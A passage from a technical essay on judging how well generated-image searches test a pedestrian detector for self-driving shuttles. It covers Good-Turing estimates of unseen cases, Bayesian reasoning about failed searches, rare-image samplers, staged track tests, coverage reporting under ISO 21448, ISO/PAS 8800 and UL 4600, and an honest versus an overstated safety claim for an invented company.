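Pal and colleagues also extend the idea from unseen kinds to kinds with fewer than τ examples, since one example is seldom enough to train or test a model. With τ = 5, they report that these kinds hold about 95% of the probability in two datasets unrelated to driving, one of finely divided movement data from wearable sensors and the other of the main diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. The figures are high partly because small samples were divided into many categories. The calculation also uses each kind's observed share as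 its probability, so kinds that never appeared get a probability of zero.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) automatically grouped three-second scenes of real traffic on German motorways into categories. They then calculated how many scenes a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it contains every category above a given frequency. For a frequency of one in 1,000, the dataset needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. In an earlier study using artificial data, *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) needed about 3,000 scenes with either 15 or 45 categories.

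The rule of three explains most of this. It takes about 3,000 scenes to see a category that occurs once in 1,000. The training set of Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 scenes, so a category that appears in it only once takes about 29,500 scenes to see, which probably explains the jump with 128 categories. They also balanced the data to make left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane about equally common, so the frequencies don't match those on real roads.

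Their criterion applies to the frequency of each missing category separately, while the Good-Turing estimate is of the total probability of all of them. Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise would each fall below any practical threshold, yet together they cause nearly all the danger.

The Good-Turing estimate requires independent observations from the same distribution as future driving. Forty frames from one trip would make a rare event look well represented, and images from a dry summer can't be used to estimate how much of what cars encounter in winter will be new. The company also shouldn't add the estimate to the uncovered mass in the bound. If the company measures the uncovered mass on randomly chosen real images, rare kinds are already included in proportion to their frequency.

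The method gives a better idea of which e to use. *STADS*, discussed below, rests on the hypothesis that the rare kinds already found contain almost all the available information about the kinds not yet found. An unrecognised failure is by definition of a kind the company hasn't seen, so the known misses most like it are those whose cause appears only once. The company's 200 known misses include 30 of these, and the generator reproduces 6 of the 30. This makes e about 0.20 and raises the probability of a serious failure from 39% to 45%. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for e runs from about 0.08 to 0.39.

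### Three readings of a failed search

Some engineers would say a failed search is no evidence at all. They can cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who remarked in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Wiles and colleagues accept the same limit for their search with generated images, which can demonstrate failures but "cannot prove their absence". The company's umbrella experiment gives this view even stronger support. When the generator had not learned to draw umbrellas, the search found nothing, whether the detector missed 18% of people with umbrellas or none.

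In that experiment e was practically zero, so by Bayes' rule a failed search should not change anyone's mind. But the company's generator can reproduce 40% of the known misses. If an unrecognised failure is of a kind it can produce, a search with suitable instructions would probably have found it, so finding nothing makes such a failure somewhat less likely. Wiles and colleagues were writing about proof, which is a much higher standard than evidence. They add in a footnote that meaningful probabilistic guarantees are possible if the generator matches the true distribution of images.

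A more moderate view is that a failed search is evidence only about the generator's own images. Böhme takes this position on fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), which treats kinds of program behaviour as species and applies the Good-Turing estimate to them. In one campaign against an image-processing library, the fuzzer made 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. A crash would count as a new path, so its probability should be no higher. After 124.8 million inputs the estimate was below one in a million. (The fuzzer used feedback, so Böhme's later work with Liyanage implies that these figures are too low.)

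Böhme concludes, against Dijkstra, that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, but a footnote restricts this claim to inputs the fuzzer can generate. The transfer bound supports the same restriction for images. A million random draws estimate q(F) to within three in a million, but the bound for the road stays at 5% because none of those draws gives information about uncovered images.

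For the miss rate, this view is close to right in practice, because the link between the generator and the road has to come from real data, and once the company has such data it would be odd not to use them. But generated images can still support a conclusion about the road. The bound of 5.15% is one, although a poor one, and the company could improve it by measuring M and the uncovered mass with more real images.

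The remaining view is that a failed search is evidence about real driving, and how strong that evidence is depends on e and s. This view gives the right answer at both extremes. If e = 0, the search provides no evidence, and if e = s = 1, it rules out a serious failure. The company must also state how it measured each number, so a critic can dispute e = 0.40 without rejecting the whole audit.

These numbers are less exact than they look. The company estimated e from misses that it happened to notice and s from failures that it planted itself, and the prior is partly a matter of judgement. An engineer who starts with a 10% probability of a serious failure ends at 6.6%, and one who starts at 90% ends at 85%, so the search won't settle their disagreement. They can still agree about the strength of the evidence. With e = 0.40 and s = 0.90, a failed search multiplies the odds of a serious failure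 by 0.64, whatever those odds were. If the company had used e = 0.95 instead, it would have multiplied them by 0.145 and ended with less than a quarter of the odds that its measurements support.

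## Widening the search and reporting what stays uncovered

The invented company's generator could not reproduce 120 of the 200 real misses. The company can test any remedy directly by checking whether it reproduces any of those 120. Crowded streets need only better instructions, because the generator draws them well when asked. For scenes that it draws badly, too rarely or never, the company needs different training data, a different sampler or images from another source.

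### Pretraining on other kinds of video

A generator trained only on driving recordings has no examples of events the cars never encountered. Pretraining on other video can supply some. Waymo gave this reason for building its world model on Genie 3 when it announced the model in February 2026. Its engineers had trained Genie 3 further for driving.

The demonstrations include a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road, palm trees in snow, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Each shows that the model can produce at least one video of the event. The announcement gives no figures on how often such requests succeed, how much the results vary, or how closely the responses of Waymo's perception models to the videos match their responses to real scenes. Each event also has many versions, and the flooded cul-de-sac is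 very different from the higher-speed flooded road behind Waymo's recall that spring.

Web video has gaps too. People film lions far more often than they film a man kneeling beside a parked van at dusk, so broad pretraining may help more with spectacular events than with the ordinary ones a pedestrian detector has to handle. To check, the company can request 100 images of each entry on its coverage list and have reviewers count how many show it.

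Waymo's model can also turn a dashcam or phone video into what the car's own cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic kind of simulation, because the scene comes from real footage. A company could test such a conversion by mounting a dashcam beside the shuttle's camera, converting the dashcam video, and comparing the detector's confidence for each pedestrian in the converted and real images.

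### A generator with different training data

Broad pretraining also often means that the generator and the detector learned from different data, which makes them less likely to share blind spots. Wiles and colleagues used Imagen, a text-to-image model trained on web data, to test classifiers trained on ImageNet. In the largest effect they found, the classifier mistook a crayfish for a chain-link fence in about one in 210,000 images when the prompt was plain, and in about one in 58 when the prompt put the crayfish in a net.

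A failure found with one generator could be specific to that generator, so the researchers repeated the test with two others. They made 30 images per instruction with DALL·E 2. Adding the flower raised the number of flies classified as bees from zero to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish classified as fences from zero to four. With Stable Diffusion, total errors rose from one to two for flies and from four to 16 for crayfish.

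They also collected 30 real photographs for each search phrase from Google Images. Mistakes for bees rose from zero to two, and mistakes for fences from zero to four. The first difference could easily be chance and the second is only suggestive, but testing on real photographs is the right kind of check. A few hundred photographs would have been enough to tell whether the differences were real.

Even with different training data, the generator did not produce a fair sample of the world. As with the Persian cats, the generated images were much easier to classify than real ones. The classifier got 18% of real crayfish wrong but only 0.93% of the generated ones. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 real crayfish. The automatic search also missed a worse failure than the one it found, which was that a green background made the classifier more likely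 to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard (0.0032% of images). When the researchers tried snow themselves, that rate was 0.016%, and the classifier got 8.15% of the images wrong in some way, compared with 0.64% for the green background. The search relies on captions of images the generator has already made, and the generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless prompted to.

Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. Cheng and colleagues built M4World, their driving world model, on an open video generator called Wan 2.1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same generator for *OpenLongTail*, a system that prepares rare driving videos for training. The two systems therefore share much of their pretraining. *OpenLongTail* also learned partly from nuScenes, as many detectors do. Before relying on a second generator, engineers should list every dataset, pretrained network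 and labelling model behind it and compare that list with the detector's.

The invented company buys a second generator, which its supplier pretrained on web video and adapted with recordings from other cities. According to the supplier's records, this generator shares no dataset or encoder with the detector. It reproduces 50 of the 120 misses that the first generator did not, bringing the total to 130 of 200 and raising e from 0.40 to 0.65. If the company searched with both generators, found nothing, and again measured s = 0.90, the probability of a serious failure would fall from 50% to 29%, compared with 39% using the first generator alone.

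The gain is less reassuring for the 30 misses whose cause appeared only once. Together the generators reproduce 12 of them, up from 6, which would lower the probability to 39% instead of 45%. The company has not yet run a search with the second generator, so it cannot claim either improvement.

### Adapting a generator with a few rare clips

Sometimes a company knows which event is missing and has a handful of recordings of it. Cheng and colleagues faced this with the trucks carrying large trees. Retraining the whole generator on so few clips could have damaged what it had already learned, so they froze it and trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for a few hundred steps. Half of the training examples came from the rare clips and half from ordinary driving, to help the generator learn the new trucks while still producing normal streets.

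Clips from the adapted generator raised the detector's recall from 1.0% to 69.7%, as described earlier. The detector's mean average precision on the regular test set hardly changed (66.7% before, 66.8% after).

That is a large gain, but it may not extend to every truck of this kind. The company's logs contain so few real clips that the labelled boxes in the test set probably show very few different trucks, and the generator could have learned from some of them. A stricter test would adapt the generator on some trucks and measure recall on others.

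The same rule applies when the adapted generator is a test tool. The invented company has three recordings of wheelchair users. If it adapts the generator with all three, it has none left to check whether the generator can draw a fourth person in a different chair. It also has to choose between training the detector on the generated images and testing the detector with them. If engineers train the detector on them, its success on further images from the same generator is weak evidence, because both models now depend on the same few recordings.

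Cheng and colleagues also show a method that needs no rare clips. An engineer edits the first image of a scene, for example by replacing a bus with a cement mixer, and the model continues the video from there. They give examples but no success rate.

### Turning rare dashcam videos into training data

*OpenLongTail* starts from real front-view recordings of rare events. It estimates the camera's path and generates the missing side and rear views, so the event ahead of the car is real but the surroundings are partly invented. Liu and colleagues used the completed recordings to train Alpamayo R1, a model that drives from camera images, and tested it in a simulator on 53 rare events. A higher score in the table means better driving.

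| Additional training data | Average | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 |
| Random clips and rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 |
| Random clips and rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 |
| As in the third row, plus clips from a Waymo dataset | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 |

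Random clips alone account for 85% of the headline rise from 0.534 to 0.748. The rare events added 0.032, nearly all of it at complex intersections, and scores for cyclists and uncommon vehicles fell slightly. The collision rate dropped from 58.8% to 11.1% with random clips and to zero with the rare events, although 11.1% may represent as few as two collisions. Evaluations of long-tail data should therefore include a comparison with ordinary data added on its own, as this table allows.

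The last row shows a different problem, which is that adding rare data helps only with the kinds of rare scene it contains. The Waymo clips improved results for cyclists and uncommon vehicles but worsened results at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues explain that the clips contain too few intersections where a person directs traffic or cones mark the lanes.

The generated views also need care in a perception test because they can be plausible and still leave out someone who was standing beside the car. On new scenes, their PSNR against the real side and rear views was between 11.7 and 13.3 decibels, far below the 27 or more that autoencoders reach when they copy an image. The invented company could run its detector on the real front view and have people review any results from the generated views.

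### Sampling for rare images

When a generator can draw an event but almost never does, a different sampler may be enough to produce it more often. *Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) starts diffusion sampling from noise with a larger spread than usual and skips the first few denoising steps. The paper illustrates the need for this with points on two rings, one holding a tenth as many points as the other. Ordinary sampling gave the sparse ring an even smaller share of points than it had in the data.

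A one-dimensional case shows why both changes are necessary. If the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the output has variance

1 + α²(γ² − 1)

where γ² is the variance of the starting noise and α is the factor by which the original signal has shrunk at the step where sampling begins. At the usual starting point α is almost zero, so a larger γ has practically no effect. If sampling starts later, at α = 0.5, and γ² = 4, the variance rises to 1.75. Values more than three standard deviations from the original mean then become about nine times as common.

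The method takes no more computation than ordinary sampling, but it is useful only within a narrow range of γ². In one of the paper's tests, precision, a score for realism, fell from 0.77 with γ² = 4 to 0.05 with γ² = 9.

Um and colleagues call an image rare if the generator itself gives it a low probability. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that this depends on the accidents of one training set, in which a dog on a plain white background might count as rare. They estimate rarity with a separate image encoder, DINOv2, which learned from 142 million varied images. The score for an image x is

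JS(x) = Σ log σᵢ(x)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian, which measure how strongly small changes to the image alter the encoder's output. Images from sparse regions of the encoder's training data tend to get low scores, so the sampler steers towards low scores once the image is clear enough to judge. Among a standard set of small photographs, the 25 lowest-scoring were mostly birds and planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft.

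The two ideas of rarity can conflict. On celebrity faces, ordinary sampling had an average score of −222, where a lower score means more unusual images. Four older rare-image methods, including *Boost-and-Skip*, scored between −139 and −203, so by this measure their images were less unusual than those from ordinary sampling. Park and Um's method scored −301. On ImageNet, three of the four older methods did slightly better than ordinary sampling. Park and Um's method has an advantage in both comparisons because it optimises the score that the researchers use to judge it.

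Neither definition is the one a driving company needs. Elephants are common in web photographs but almost unknown on city streets, while pedestrians seen through a dirty windscreen at dusk are common on the streets but almost unknown in web photographs. A sampler that avoids what is common on the web may therefore produce more ostriches but no more wheelchair users. The company can check this by drawing 10,000 images with the new sampler and 10,000 without it, then counting the entries from its coverage list in each set. It should use the new sampler's images only to look for failures because, like a guided search, they don't give a miss rate.

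### Simulators, staged scenes and targeted photographs

Some entries will be impossible to produce with any generator the company can obtain. A graphics simulator places objects by their coordinates, so an engineer can lay a person across the lane even if no camera has recorded one there. Its weakness is still that simulated scenes look different from real ones.

Staged scenes avoid that problem. On a closed track, the invented company photographs 60 volunteers, each lying on the road, at different distances and in different light. The detector misses 18 of them, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 43%. The search of generated images had never included a request for a person on the ground.

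Staging is still simulation. The volunteers lie more tidily than someone who has been hit by a car, and the track has no parked vans or bystanders. But the company can check the simulator against the photographs by recreating all 60 scenes in it and comparing the results scene by scene, since matching totals are not enough. Suppose the detector misses 19 of the simulated people, close to the real 18, but only 7 people are missed in both sets. Chance alone would produce about 6 shared misses, so the simulator would have about the right miss rate but almost no ability to predict which people the detector misses.

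The company can test the detector on wheelchair users without a simulator or a track, by asking local residents who use wheelchairs to be photographed at real crossings. If the detector missed none of 60 people in different chairs, the rule of three would put its miss rate in such scenes below about 5%. With 300 people and no misses, the rate would be below about 1%.

### The coverage list after the search

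A reader of the safety case needs to know which events the search reached. The company sorts the 319 pairs of conditions on its coverage list into three groups. A pair is *tested* if an instruction asked for it, reviewers confirmed that the images show it, and the search used its full budget on it. It is *producible but untested* if at least 5 of 100 requested images show it but the search did not include it. Otherwise it is *not producible*. "Not producible" is a practical label, since a diffusion model can in principle output almost anything.

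| Status | First generator | Both generators |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 214 pairs | 214 pairs |
| Producible but untested | 62 pairs | 81 pairs |
| Not producible | 43 pairs | 24 pairs |

The engineers requested 231 pairs, but reviewers could not find 17 of them in the images. The second generator moves 19 pairs from the bottom row to the middle one, but no further, because nobody has searched with it. The 24 pairs still in the bottom row include all 23 with a person lying down. Both generators' layout maps have a single code for people, and both nearly always draw people upright.

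Counting pairs gives a common pair the same weight as a rare one, so the company also reports that 71% of its 2,000 ordinary images contain only pairs of conditions that had been tested. For each untested or unproducible entry, it records who will deal with the gap and any other evidence, such as the 18 misses on the track.

### What the standards ask

Three documents are relevant to such a report, and none sets a minimum level of realism for a simulation. The only published edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, dates from 2022, and a revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. The 2022 edition sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. It has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and the second covers the risk that remains from unknown hazardous ones. A failed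 search belongs mostly under the clause for unknown scenarios, while the 200 known misses and the people on the track belong under the clause for known ones.

ISO published the second document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews driving datasets against the properties set out in ISO/PAS 8800, such as completeness and representativeness. These two properties can conflict, as the paper suggests when it rates a survey of anomaly datasets as addressing completeness explicitly but representativeness only partly. Adding 500 clips of tree-carrying trucks makes a dataset more complete, but it also makes those trucks far more common in the dataset than on real roads.

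According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the matching data requirements. In the invented audit, that link would have shown before the search began that people on the ground were missing from the data. But ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines on software tools that use AI. A learned generator used for testing is arguably such a tool, so the company has to make its own case for trusting it.

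ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves the company to work out what miss rate is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, and argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

The third document, UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its current third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), prescribes topics that a safety case must address. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) specifies that a safety case concerns a particular application in a specified environment. A safety case that relies on generated images therefore needs evidence that they resemble what the shuttle's cameras record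 in this city, such as the reproduction rates, the object counts and the paired photographs from the track.

### Driving restrictions and monitoring

The company may be able to avoid a condition it cannot test. ISO lists functional restrictions as a way to reduce risk. The invented company keeps its shuttles off 40 mph roads when there is standing water, because its generators render puddles on those roads instead of flooded lanes.

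A restriction also changes the operating distribution. Suppose such roads make up 1% of all driving and are entirely uncovered. Excluding them lowers the uncovered share from 5% of all driving to about 4% of the remaining driving. A restriction works only if the company can recognise the condition in advance. It can check a rain gauge, but it cannot predict when a person will be lying in the road, so for that gap the company needs a better detector or another sensor. The company should also log how often shuttles end up in excluded conditions.

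Monitoring during operation can catch what the list left out. ISO includes a clause on the operation phase, with topics to observe and a process for resolving problems. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives pedestrians missed by a single sensor as an example of an early indicator and collisions as a late one. The shuttles can count pedestrians that the lidar finds and the camera detector misses, but that count will exclude anyone both sensors miss.

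An indicator is most useful if the company writes down beforehand what value would prove the indicator wrong. From its 2,000 ordinary images, the company estimated that 1.2% of future images would show a new combination of person, posture and light. In 1,000 images from new trips, it should therefore see about 12. If it sees 40, the original sample did not represent the city, and the company has to revise the coverage list, the reproduction rate and everything it calculated from them.

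### Two versions of the claim

The company's first draft for the safety case reads as follows.

> Our detector found every pedestrian in 40,000 simulated street scenes, including rare and dangerous ones. This shows that it detects pedestrians reliably throughout the city.

The evidence supports something longer and much less reassuring.

> We searched 40,000 images, generated from 200 recorded instructions, for pedestrians that the detector missed. We found no misses among people who were at least half visible and whose box was at least 60 pixels along its longer side. The same search found 36 of the 40 failures we had planted in copies of the detector. The generator learned from the same recordings as the detector, and it reproduced 80 of 200 real misses but only 6 of the 30 whose cause we had seen once. The search therefore lowers our probability of a further serious failure from 50% to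 about 45%, and hardly at all for scenes we did not request. It gives no useful limit on the miss rate in the city. The detector has known weaknesses. It missed the pedestrian in 31 of 8,000 generated images of crowded streets, and it missed 18 of 60 people lying on a test track. Of the 319 pairs of conditions on our list, we have not searched 81, and our generators cannot produce another 24. The shuttles do not use 40 mph roads with standing water.

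Every number in the first draft is correct, but the draft draws a conclusion about the city from the generator's images without mentioning the 120 misses that the generator could not reproduce. "Rare and dangerous" is also misleading because it describes the scenes that the engineers thought of and leaves out the one found on the track.

The second version is also easier to challenge, because a critic can ask for the 200 instructions, dispute the 50% or propose other failures to plant. The second version applies only to one trained detector and one generator at recorded settings. If the engineers retrain the detector to find people on the ground, they will have to run the search again, because retraining may have introduced a new failure.
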